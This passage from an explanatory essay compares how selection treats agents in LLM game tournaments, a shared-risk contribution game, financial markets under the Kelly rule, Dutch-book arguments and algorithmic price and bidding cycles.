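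Each tournament had five phases. After a phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided each strategy's average score per move by the mean for all strategies, squared the result, and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by it. They then rounded these numbers and adjusted them to keep the population the same size. The table shows the number of copies of each model in the first and last phases.

| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini | OpenAI | Most numerous at the end |
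|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 10% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Basic models | 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Advanced models | 10% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Advanced models | 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | All equal (2) |
| Advanced models | 75% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Advanced models, with a random player put back each phase | 10% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |
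| Three language models, Bayesian and a random player | 10% | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 | Gemini and Bayesian (6 each) |

In the last tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku went from 4 copies to 5. The paper's discussion doesn't match these counts in two places. It describes the basic OpenAI model as declining at 25%, and it lists Gemini with 4 copies instead of 3 in the tournament with the returning random player.

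Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a gain or loss of one copy could easily be luck. The result with a 75% chance of stopping after each round is much too large to be luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2.2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated on 95.7% and was gone by the third phase. Self-interest can explain Gemini's success without any spite. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match, always cooperating earns an average of 4 points per match and always defecting earns 5.33. When the chance of stopping is 25%, cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8. Gemini therefore grew by playing the way that earned it the most points, although its descendants mostly met other defectors and earned 1 point per move.

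Gemini and OpenAI had almost the same average score per move in the 75% tournament, 2.207 and 2.171. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that Gemini beat the population average in each phase and OpenAI didn't. OpenAI's average probably stayed up because its copies were eliminated before the later phases, when nearly everyone defected and points were scarce. So an agent's lifetime average score can be a poor guide to whether selection favoured it.

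The Bayesian program is the contestant that most resembles an expected-utility maximizer. It keeps probabilities for four simple strategies its opponent might be using, updates them after each move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. It grew from 2 copies to 7 in the 10% tournament with advanced models and shared first place in two others, but it died out at 75%. Modelling the opponent clearly helped in some long matches. It may have mattered less in matches that averaged 1.3 rounds, since they gave the program little to learn from.

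### Five models and a shared risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied population size directly. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability p.

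If each player contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p), where p is the risk. That is 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%, so the group should contribute only if the risk is above 50%.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five production models. The table shows how each model did in 110 games against copies of itself, at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. The last column compares each model's expected payoff with the best a group could achieve.

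| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Apart from Grok, the models contributed nearly the same amount at every positive risk level. Their contributions at risks below and above 50% differed by at most 0.2 units. Human groups in the original version of this experiment reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. A very cautious player might contribute even at 10% risk, but caution can't explain contributing at zero risk, when it costs the player money and helps nobody.

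However, the standard prompt gave the models no goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen. Grok still contributed 36.7. Even with this goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at 10% risk (7.7) to contributing the fair share at 90% (20.1). The models' failure to respond to risk wasn't always due to ignorance. In separate calls under the standard prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked whether contributing or keeping the money would earn more, but their contributions barely changed with the risk.

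Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners and calculated its best response by checking every possible sequence of moves. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute the fair share, which most models tended to do anyway. No model consistently found the best response. This measure is somewhat harsh, because the models didn't know their partners followed scripts and might reasonably have contributed early on to see what would happen.

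Contributions made after the outcome was certain are harder to justify. With partners who always gave the maximum, Grok wasted 16.2 units per game on them and Qwen 8.1, while the others wasted about 1 or less. Some of this waste may come from bad arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

Players in the same group share a pool and a lottery, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others unless they all lose everything. Qwen often gained this advantage by contributing 2 in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing. When five Gemini players and one Qwen player faced a 90% risk, Qwen averaged 9.52 and each Gemini player 9.16. Six Gemini players would have earned 20 each, so Qwen, like the winner in the two-firm market, earned more than its rivals but much less than was possible.

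Huynh and colleagues put the payoffs from these games into a simulation in which agents tend to copy others that earn more. New models arrive rarely, so each takes over or disappears before the next. In a population of six (one table), Qwen had the largest long-run share: 89% at low risk (10%), 66% at moderate risk (50%) and 47% at high risk (90%). Selection made the groups worse at avoiding disaster. At high risk, the selected models would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

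Gemini took over essentially all of a population of 30 at moderate and high risk. In the full simulation, it started winning at seven agents under high risk and at eight under moderate risk, only one or two more than the six who play each game. For example, suppose one Qwen agent joins six Gemini agents at high risk, and each agent plays with five of the other six, chosen at random. A Gemini agent then plays without Qwen one time in six, so it averages (5/6)(9.16) + (1/6)(20) ≈ 11.0, more than Qwen's 9.52. At low risk, Qwen won in both small and large populations, with an average payoff of 19.5 out of a possible 36.

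These winners stayed the same under stronger selection, in populations of 60 and 120, and in at least 90% of the statistical resamples. They changed under weak selection: in a population of six, no model's share exceeded 34%, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at moderate and high risk. The winners also depended on which models took part. GPT-5.6 Luna won the population of six at all three risk levels when Qwen was excluded, and the population of 30 at moderate and high risk when Gemini was excluded.

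The prompt may matter even more, because the simulation used only games with the standard wording. Deleting two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 in games against itself, so the model that won by contributing least might not have done so under another prompt. Each condition had only ten games, all in English, and Huynh and colleagues don't claim the results hold for language models in general.

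Gemini won the larger populations with an almost fixed rule. In games against copies of itself, 99.7% of its players contributed exactly 2 in every round, whatever the risk. At high risk, that rule produces the best possible result for the group, so selection would not favor an agent that worked out the answer instead. An agent that weighed the risk might have an advantage if the risk kept changing, but each simulation held the risk fixed, and none of the five models weighed it properly under the standard prompt.

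## Whether markets select expected-utility maximizers

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition generally favours agents that happen to follow a suitable rule, as Gemini did in the shared-risk game. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition removes firms and investors that don't act as if they were maximizing, so we can treat the survivors as maximizers however they make decisions.

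### Friedman's hypothesis and Koopmans's objection

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the hypothesis to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. In 1950, Alchian argued only that firms survive if they make a profit, for whatever reason, and that they just have to be better than their actual rivals. Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms whose behaviour is consistent with maximizing returns gain the resources to expand and that other firms lose them, so economists may assume that firms maximize profit.

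Schaffer's spiteful firms, which give up some profit to reduce their rivals' profits by more, are one exception. Tjalling Koopmans raised a more basic objection in 1957. If selection is our reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote, we should model the selection itself, because it implies profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, built such a model and found that Koopmans was right to worry. Its firms fund each period's production from earnings kept from the last one. Under reasonable conditions, only profit maximizers survive, as Friedman expected, but the market may never reach equilibrium. Suppose the growers of some crop have a good year and plant more. The larger harvest lowers the price, growers of something else become more profitable, and they expand. If prices respond strongly enough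 to output, these shifts can continue forever. Even though every surviving firm maximizes profit, the economy can then produce less than its resources allow, and a forecast that assumed equilibrium prices would be wrong.

Maximizers can also fail when profits are random. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to pay out as dividends. Owners who maximize the expected value of those dividends limit the firm's reserves, and a long enough run of losses will use up any limited reserve. The firms most likely to survive keep more money than their owners would like.

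Outside funding doesn't solve the problem. If all investors know which firms maximize profit, the other firms never get funded, so there are none for the market to eliminate. If investors disagree, some will fund badly run firms. Blume and Easley give examples in which these mistaken investors grow wealthier and keep the firms they favour in business, so which firms survive depends on which investors do.

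### The Kelly rule

Consider an investor who can make an even-money bet again and again, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Staking a fraction f of current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Because the results multiply, long-run growth depends on the average change in the logarithm of wealth:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to bet the fraction that maximizes this rate. The table compares this bet with larger ones for someone who starts with 100.

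| Stake each round | Average change in log wealth | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.020 | 749 | 148 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 3 | 259 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | 0 | 619 |

The last column ranks the stakes in the opposite order from the other two, so an agent that maximizes expected money stakes everything every time. Its chance of still being solvent after ten rounds is 0.6% (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). If it is solvent, it has 1,024 times its original wealth, and this rare outcome makes its expected wealth so high. The agent is perfectly coherent, because it knew the odds and made the right choice each time by its own standards.

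An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth is also coherent, and it stakes 20%. So a coherent agent can choose either the stake that makes its wealth grow fastest or the one that almost guarantees ruin.

An incoherent agent can also do well, because this bet selects for the size of the stake. A bettor might always stake 20% out of habit, and also be willing to pay to swap red chips for blue, blue for green, and green for red. Its preferences about chips are circular, but its wealth grows exactly as fast as that of the agent with logarithmic utility unless somebody starts selling chip swaps.

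### Trading at prices the investors set

Investors' own trades set the prices in a market, whereas a casino's odds stay the same however much anyone wins. Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, use a simple model of this with two assets, one that pays out if an event happens and one that pays out if it doesn't. Traders reinvest everything each round, and the price of the first asset equals the average share of wealth that traders put into it, weighted by each trader's wealth.

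Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. An accurate trader puts 60% of its wealth into the first asset, and a second trader splits its wealth equally. When the event happens, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it doesn't, the factor is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These factors are the same as for the 20% bet, so relative wealth grows by an average of 0.020 per round on a log scale. Here the Kelly rule means dividing one's money according to the true probabilities.

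This selection works slowly. If the traders start out equally rich, the one who splits equally still owns about 12% of all wealth after 100 typical rounds. Traders with wrong beliefs can therefore influence prices for a long time before they disappear. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) notes that Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield have studied how survival relates to influence on prices.

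Blume and Easley had reached a more general result in 1992. According to their 2007 survey, a trader whose rule for saving and investing makes its share of wealth grow fastest in all circumstances eventually owns everything, and prices end up as if nobody else were trading. A patient trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would choose this winning rule. But traders with other utility functions can be rational and still lose, sometimes to traders whose rules no rational investor would adopt.

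Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2008), in *Evolutionary Finance*, model each investor as a rule for dividing money among assets, without reference to utility, and study which rules gain wealth. Under a version of the Kelly rule, investors divide their money in proportion to each asset's expected payoff. Blume and Easley report that this rule drives out other simple rules when everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth. The proof doesn't depend on why an investor follows the rule.

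### Patience and accurate beliefs in complete markets

In the 1992 model, traders follow rules given in advance. In Sandroni (2000) and in Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), traders instead choose how much to save and what to buy to maximize expected utility, and they correctly anticipate future prices. In these models, their attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives.

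The result requires complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible course of events. One such claim might pay a dollar in March if it rains in January and stays dry in February. Let q be the probability that a trader originally gave to the events that have actually happened by time t. Let β be the trader's discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, and let u′(c) be the value it places on a little more consumption. The trader buys claims until β^t × q × u′(c) is proportional to their price. Everyone faces the same prices, so for any two traders

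u′₂(c₂) / u′₁(c₁) = constant × (β₁/β₂)^t × (q₁/q₂).

Suppose the two traders are equally patient and only the first has accurate beliefs. Then q₁/q₂ grows without limit as evidence accumulates, and the left side must grow too. Because the model limits total output, the first trader's consumption is also limited, and its u′ can't approach zero. The second trader's u′ must therefore rise without limit, which happens only as its consumption falls to zero. The traders' attitudes to risk can change how fast this happens, but not which trader's consumption falls to zero.

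The theorem applies only to traders who would do almost anything to avoid having nothing. It therefore doesn't cover the agent that stakes everything, which values money linearly and so cares no more about its last dollar than about any other.

Patience can make up for bad beliefs. In the earlier example of an event with a 60% chance, suppose the second trader believes the chance is 50%. It loses 0.020 per round on a log scale because of that belief. But if its discount factor is 0.99 and the accurate trader's is 0.95, it gains ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.041 per round from patience. The trader with the wrong belief therefore survives, while the accurate trader spends too quickly to stay in the market.

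All the traders in this theorem maximize expected utility, so it can't show that incoherent traders lose to coherent ones. The closest it comes is Blume and Easley's result that, other things equal, markets select for traders who use Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. Among these, markets favour traders with fewer unknowns to learn about. But a trader who starts with the right belief and never learns does at least as well as the best learner.

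When markets are incomplete, even accurate and patient traders can disappear. Suppose some investors are far too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. A rational trader may then decide saving isn't worthwhile at that price and consume more now. Blume and Easley point out that this choice is optimal for the trader, but the trader's savings dwindle and the optimists end up with the wealth. Sandroni found, however, that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs have an advantage even in incomplete markets.

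Risk attitudes matter again when the economy grows, because consumption no longer has a limit. Muraviev finds that in a growing economy with complete markets, less risk-averse investors outlast others who are otherwise the same. When investors misjudge how informative a public signal is, one who wrongly dismisses it as noise may survive while one who trusts it far too much is eliminated. Muraviev still regards the results as largely confirming the hypothesis, since the investor with the most accurate forecast usually wins when only beliefs differ.

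### Wrong beliefs and markets without a winner

Overconfidence can make up for too much caution. Suppose an investor knows that the even-money bet has a 60% chance of winning, but cautiously stakes only 5%. Its log wealth grows by 0.009 per round. Another investor has logarithmic utility and wrongly believes the chance is 65%, so it stakes 30%. Its log wealth grows by 0.015 per round, and it gradually becomes much richer than the first.

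De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann made a similar argument in 1991 about noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, and concluded that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that prices in the 1991 model are set from outside, as in the casino, so the traders aren't really trading with one another. If overconfident traders owned nearly everything, their beliefs would set the prices, and rational traders might profit from the errors. An earlier paper by the same four economists showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns because they take more risk. That result doesn't show who survives either, because the agent that staked everything also had the highest expected wealth.

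A market where traders set the prices doesn't always produce a winner. In *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2014), traders look at prices before deciding how to invest but can't foresee future prices, so a rule that does well at one set of prices may do badly at another.

Suppose the event has a 50% chance. One trader believes the chance is 30% and another believes it is 70%. Both maximize expected utility in the next round, with utility equal to −1 divided by wealth, which makes them more cautious than traders with logarithmic utility. The formula in Bottazzi and Dindo's 2013 paper gives the following shares.

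| Price of the first asset | Share invested in it by the 30% believer | Share invested in it by the 70% believer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 70% |

When the 30% believer owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.30. At that price, the 70% believer invests 50%, which matches the true probability, and gains on its rival by an average of 0.087 per round on a log scale. Once the 70% believer owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.70 and the advantage reverses. Whichever trader is close to disappearing recovers, so neither takes over and prices keep fluctuating, although both traders are coherent throughout.

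A third trader with the same utility function and the correct belief wouldn't necessarily gain the most. At a price of 0.30, it would invest about 40% in the first asset and gain 0.065 per round on the 30% believer, less than the trader who wrongly believed 70%. A trader who always invested 50% would be harder to beat. Bottazzi and Dindo show more generally that a market dominated by their version of the Kelly rule is never unstable, whatever other rules enter. Without such a trader, their model may have several possible outcomes, and chance can determine which one occurs.

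These results don't contradict Sandroni or Blume and Easley, who assume that traders correctly anticipate future prices. Bottazzi and Dindo consider that assumption very demanding, because traders would have to agree on future prices and be right about them.

Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, gives a different reason why rational agents might die out. If passengers must choose between a sound ferry and a leaking one, the rational passengers all board the sound ferry, while irrational ones may board either. If the sound ferry happens to sink and the leaking one arrives, all the survivors are irrational.

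In the model, firms choose between two technologies in each period. The better one works with a probability P above one half, and when it fails, the other one works. Firms that choose the wrong technology go out of business. Rational firms always choose the better one, so the chance that any of them survive t periods is P^t, which falls to zero as t grows. A firm that chooses at random is more likely to fail than a rational firm, but some of the random firms always choose the technology that works. Kuhle also models investors who can diversify. The rational ones all hold the same market portfolio and eventually fail in the same crash.

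The argument depends on there being infinitely many firms of each type. If P is 90%, the rational firms have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods. If a hundred other firms each toss a coin every period, the chance that at least one survives that long is only 9%. It would take about 440 coin-tossing firms to match the rational firms' chance over ten periods, and about 136,000 over twenty. The surviving coin-tossing firms would have to multiply quickly between periods to keep their advantage.

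Kuhle's model shows that a whole group can become vulnerable when its members all make the same good decision. But this vulnerability comes from the firms' goals rather than their coherence. An agent that wanted its kind to survive could coherently choose the worse technology whenever enough others had already chosen the better one.

### Investors who break the axioms

We can give incoherent investors the same bets to see how they fare. A loss-averse investor compares each outcome with its current wealth and gives losses extra weight. Its reference point changes with its wealth, so no single utility function over wealth describes its choices.

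Suppose this investor counts each unit lost as heavily as k units gained, so that k = 1 corresponds to the coherent agent that maximizes expected money. A stake of f in the even-money bet is then worth 0.6f − 0.4kf to the investor, which is positive if k is below 1.5. With k = 1.4, the investor stakes everything on every bet and is almost certainly ruined. With k = 2, it never bets and keeps what it has, though it falls steadily behind a Kelly bettor. Here, the investor that departs further from coherence is the one that stays solvent.

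An ambiguity-averse investor is reluctant to rely on probabilities it doesn't know. It might consider any chance of winning between 55% and 65% possible, and judge each option by the chance least favourable to that option. This can violate independence. If the investor otherwise has logarithmic utility, it treats the even-money bet as having a 55% chance of winning and stakes 10% of its wealth. Its log wealth grows by 0.015 per round, compared with 0.020 under the Kelly rule.

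The same investor violates an axiom but may still survive alongside an accurate trader who sets the market price at 0.60. A bet in either direction looks bad in the worst case, so the investor buys equal numbers of the two assets. Its wealth is then the same whatever happens, and its share of total wealth doesn't change.

Suppose instead that the economy produces 50% more when the event happens. Holding an equal share of everything is then a gamble on the event, and in the investor's worst case the event has only a 55% chance. The investor therefore puts 55% of its money into the first asset and loses ground to the accurate trader by 0.005 per round until it has nothing left. Its preferences haven't changed, so whether violating an axiom drives an investor out of the market depends on the risks in the economy as well as on the axiom.

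### When competing sellers protect incoherent buyers

None of these investors met a trader who designed offers to exploit them. Economists call a series of such offers a Dutch book, also known as a money pump. More competition can lead to fewer of these traders and slower losses.

*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) starts with a person who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life. The mistake costs them nothing, because they can buy apples at the usual price in a competitive market. If they believed that only one farm's apples would work, that farm could charge them a very high price.

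Laibson's main example is a consumer who has 3 units to consume on day one, 2 on day two and 1 on day three. Each day, the consumer gives later days half the weight of the present one. On day one, it values days two and three equally and expects to still do so on day two. But on day two, it values that day twice as much as day three. The table shows what happens when the consumer trades with a single trader who sets the terms and when it trades in a competitive market.

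| | Single trader | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader leaves the consumer with less to consume every day. In the competitive market, the consumer swaps half a unit of day-two consumption for half a unit on day three, then changes its mind and swaps back at the same price. It loses nothing because competition has removed traders' profit.

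In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds for a broad class of consumers whose preferences change over time, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The result weakens Omohundro's argument that rivals will push agents toward rationality, because an incoherent agent may keep its money and stay incoherent if enough rivals compete to exploit it.

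The theorem requires current and future prices to be known and fixed, as Selden and Wei (2015) explain in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. Preferences must also be time-separable, which means that what someone consumes on one day doesn't affect how they value consumption on another. Laibson and Yariv constructed an example without separable preferences in which a Dutch book occurs even in a competitive market. But separability isn't always necessary. Selden and Wei describe consumers whose preferences change but who buy exactly what some consumer with unchanging preferences would have bought. These consumers are also safe from Dutch books in a competitive market, and their purchases alone wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

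The theorem also assumes that trading is free. If each swap in the example cost a small fee, the consumer would finish the circle slightly poorer. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour. A consumer who knew it would swap back tomorrow wouldn't pay to swap today.

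Even without a Dutch book, trading can make the consumer worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken any units from it. But by its preferences on each of the three days, it would have been better off not trading.

Competition may also fail to protect buyers who overlook part of the price. Suppose a bank account costs 100 a year to provide, and half the customers run up 60 in fees that they didn't expect. The other half avoid the fees with a little effort, which they would pay 10 to be spared. Competing banks then charge 70 for the account and make up the difference from the fees. If a new bank advertises a plain account for 100 and explains its rivals' fees, the customers who understand will stay where they are and avoid the fees, because 70 plus the effort is equivalent to only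 80. The others go on paying 130, and no bank can make money by warning them.

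## Price and bidding cycles among competing algorithms

Unlike the banks in the last example, sellers in some markets never settle on a price. They undercut one another in small steps until one jumps back to a high price, and then the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it in 1925. It looks a lot like the cycle that naive self-play produces in rock-paper-scissors. If price cycles worked the same way, they would support the specialist lesson that competition keeps exploitable agents in circulation.

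### An Edgeworth cycle on a grid of seven prices

Maskin and Tirole showed in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* that two fully rational firms can produce such a cycle. In their example, the firms sell identical goods, have no costs and take turns setting a price, which each firm keeps until its next turn. Customers all buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices match. The firms can choose any whole-number price from 0 to 6, and the total profits at those prices are 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so a monopolist would charge 3.

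Each firm sets its price one step below its rival's, or two steps below if the rival charges 6. If the rival charges 0, the firm either resets to 5 or stays at 0 and leaves the reset to its rival. The table shows one cycle, starting when firm A resets.

| Move | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resets | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B undercuts | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A undercuts | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
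| B undercuts | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A undercuts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| B undercuts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Undercutting is profitable because each firm expects the other to do it. A firm facing a price of 3 could match it and earn 4.5, but its rival would then cut to 2 on the next turn, so the firm does better to cut to 2 first and earn 8. A firm facing a price of 1 gives up the 2.5 it could earn by matching and cuts to 0, which leaves its rival to decide whether to reset the price.

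The firm that resets earns 14 over the six moves and its rival earns 16, so each would rather the other went first. In equilibrium they randomize. If they care almost as much about future profit as present profit, Maskin and Tirole's formula gives a 70% chance of a reset at each turn. A full cycle then takes 6.4 moves on average and yields 30 in total, or about 4.7 per move, which is 52% of what a monopolist would earn. Maskin and Tirole prove that in any symmetric equilibrium of this type, the firms together earn at least half the monopoly profit on average.

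Both firms in this cycle are coherent. They maximize their long-run profit and correctly anticipate each other's rule. A firm chooses 4 when its rival charges 5 and may choose 5 when its rival charges 0. These choices don't make its preferences circular, because it faces a different situation each time.

Equally rational firms in the same market could also charge 3 forever and earn 4.5 each per move, because fear of a price war would stop either from cutting its price. So whether prices cycle or stay steady doesn't show whether the firms are rational. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, searched by computer for equilibria in more realistic markets, including some with three firms, differing products or limited capacity, and found cycles in many of them.

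### Petrol stations and online sellers

Canadian petrol prices have followed this pattern. *Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-Based Pricing, and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Noel, 2007) found sharp cycles in some markets, while prices in others tracked costs or seldom moved. Cycles were more common where there were more small firms. A separate study, *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, used twelve-hourly prices from individual Toronto stations and found that smaller firms were more likely to start the undercutting and larger firms the increases. *Price Cycles and Price Leadership in Gasoline Markets* found much the same in Ontario in 2007 and 2008, with brands such as Esso and Shell leading the increases and independents undercutting them.

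These petrol firms kept the same roles over time, whereas the firms in Maskin and Tirole's model are identical and either may raise its price to restart the cycle. A firm with many stations probably gains more from a general price rise and can bring one about more easily.

Online sellers can leave pricing to software. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. To avoid price wars, the companies that make these tools developed resetting strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted one, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Price cycles were still fairly rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.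 Where they occurred, a model in which sellers choose a rule and leave it running fitted the data better than Maskin and Tirole's model.

The seven-price grid can show why sellers might choose different rules. Suppose an undercutter always prices one step below its rival, down to 0. A resetter does the same while its rival charges 3 or more, and otherwise jumps to 5. Two undercutters end up at 0 and earn nothing. When an undercutter meets a resetter, they cut the price to 4, 3 and 2, and then the resetter returns to 5. Two resetters follow the same path, and whichever resets first has to do so every time. The table gives the average profit per move for the rule in each row, assuming that two resetters are equally likely to be the one that keeps resetting.

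| | Against an undercutter | Against a resetter |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutter | 0 | 6 |
| Resetter | 2.25 | 4.125 |

Each rule does best against the other, so neither takes over. If sellers meet at random and the more profitable rule spreads, the population settles at about 55% resetters. The mix of rules then stays constant, but prices keep cycling in every market with a resetter. Total profit in those markets is 8.25 per move, or 92% of the monopoly level, because prices never reach the bottom. These crude rules earn much more together than the two rational firms do in Maskin and Tirole's cycle.

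### Bidding for search advertisements

Bids can cycle too, rising in small steps and then collapsing. In the early 2000s, the search company Overture sold advertising positions by first-price auction, in which an advertiser paid its own bid for each click. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives an example with two advertisers, who value a click at $0.60 and $0.80. If the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top position with $0.61. The first can't profitably beat that, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05 and keeps the second position for less. The second now needs only $0.06 to stay on top. The two then outbid each other a cent at a time until the top bid is $0.61 again.

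Some advertisers used software to do this. Edelman and Ostrovsky studied bids in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003 and found the resulting sawtooth pattern in most keywords most of the time. With two competing bidders, the one who valued the top position more held it only half the time. They estimate that an auction designed to make truthful bidding the best strategy would have raised Overture's revenue from popular keywords by at least 7%, but their estimates imply that it would have reduced revenue from the average keyword by about a third.

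Search engines later adopted rules based on the second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the next bidder offered. With one position for sale, this removes the reason for the cycle. The advertiser who values a click at $0.80 pays about $0.60 whether it bids $0.61 or $0.80, so it can leave its bid unchanged. With several positions for sale, an advertiser may still prefer to bid low and take a cheaper position.

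In 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. The median advertisement stayed on top for only 14 minutes on each site, and they concluded that strategic bidding was still widespread. But the median makes the rankings look less stable than they were. In the sequence they print for "arthritis" on Google, one advertisement was on top about 98% of the time and lost its place for only one check at a time. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, however, two advertisements traded places all afternoon.

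Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data from 2005, so they couldn't tell whether bids were still climbing and collapsing. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* found evidence of cycles in detailed bidding records from two leading search engines and showed that cycles can occur in both first- and second-price auctions. The rule change therefore removed one cause of cycling but not all of them. It also reduced the value of software that was mainly good at finding the lowest winning bid, although neither the software nor its rivals had changed.

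### Language models that set prices

Much of the research on pricing algorithms has used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that competing Q-learners can end up charging more than the Nash equilibrium price, but finds little evidence that firms widely use this method. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a broader set of algorithms.

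In the main market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost 0.10 per unit. In each period they set prices at the same time, and 1,000 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. No customer pays more than 0.36. Most sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, and the lowest three (0.10, 0.113 and 0.126) make up the competitive region. If both sellers charge 0.126, each sells 500 units and earns 13. A seller that cut its price to 0.113 would win all the customers but make half the profit on each, so it would still earn 13.

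Bichler and colleagues first ran seven standard learning algorithms in every pairing for 10 million periods. Most pairs ended in the competitive region, including 20 of the 21 that didn't involve an algorithm called UCB. Two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest price. Pairs settled faster when the algorithms had more information. A full-information learner uses its rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, while a bandit learner observes only the profit from the price it charged. Pairs of full-information learners settled within 10,000 periods, but pairs with no full-information learner took a median of 600,000.

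The language-model sellers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in several deployments, each a combination of prompt, memory, data and answer format.

| | Summary seller (D-S-25) | History seller (P-R-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Statistics on the prices it charged over the last 75 periods | A record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices |
| Returns | A probability for each of the 21 prices | One price |
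| Decides | Every 25 periods | Every period |
| Instruction | Choose prices that perform well | Maximize long-run profit |

The summary seller earned 71 to 72% of the combined profit against each of four standard learners, in ten runs of 2,000 periods per opponent. It did this mainly by charging less, and toward the end it had the lower price in 57 to 60% of periods. Its rivals were still inexperienced, since bandit learners have barely started learning after 2,000 periods. Like a specialist that wins by beating weak players, the summary seller would need a steady supply of weak rivals to keep earning this much.

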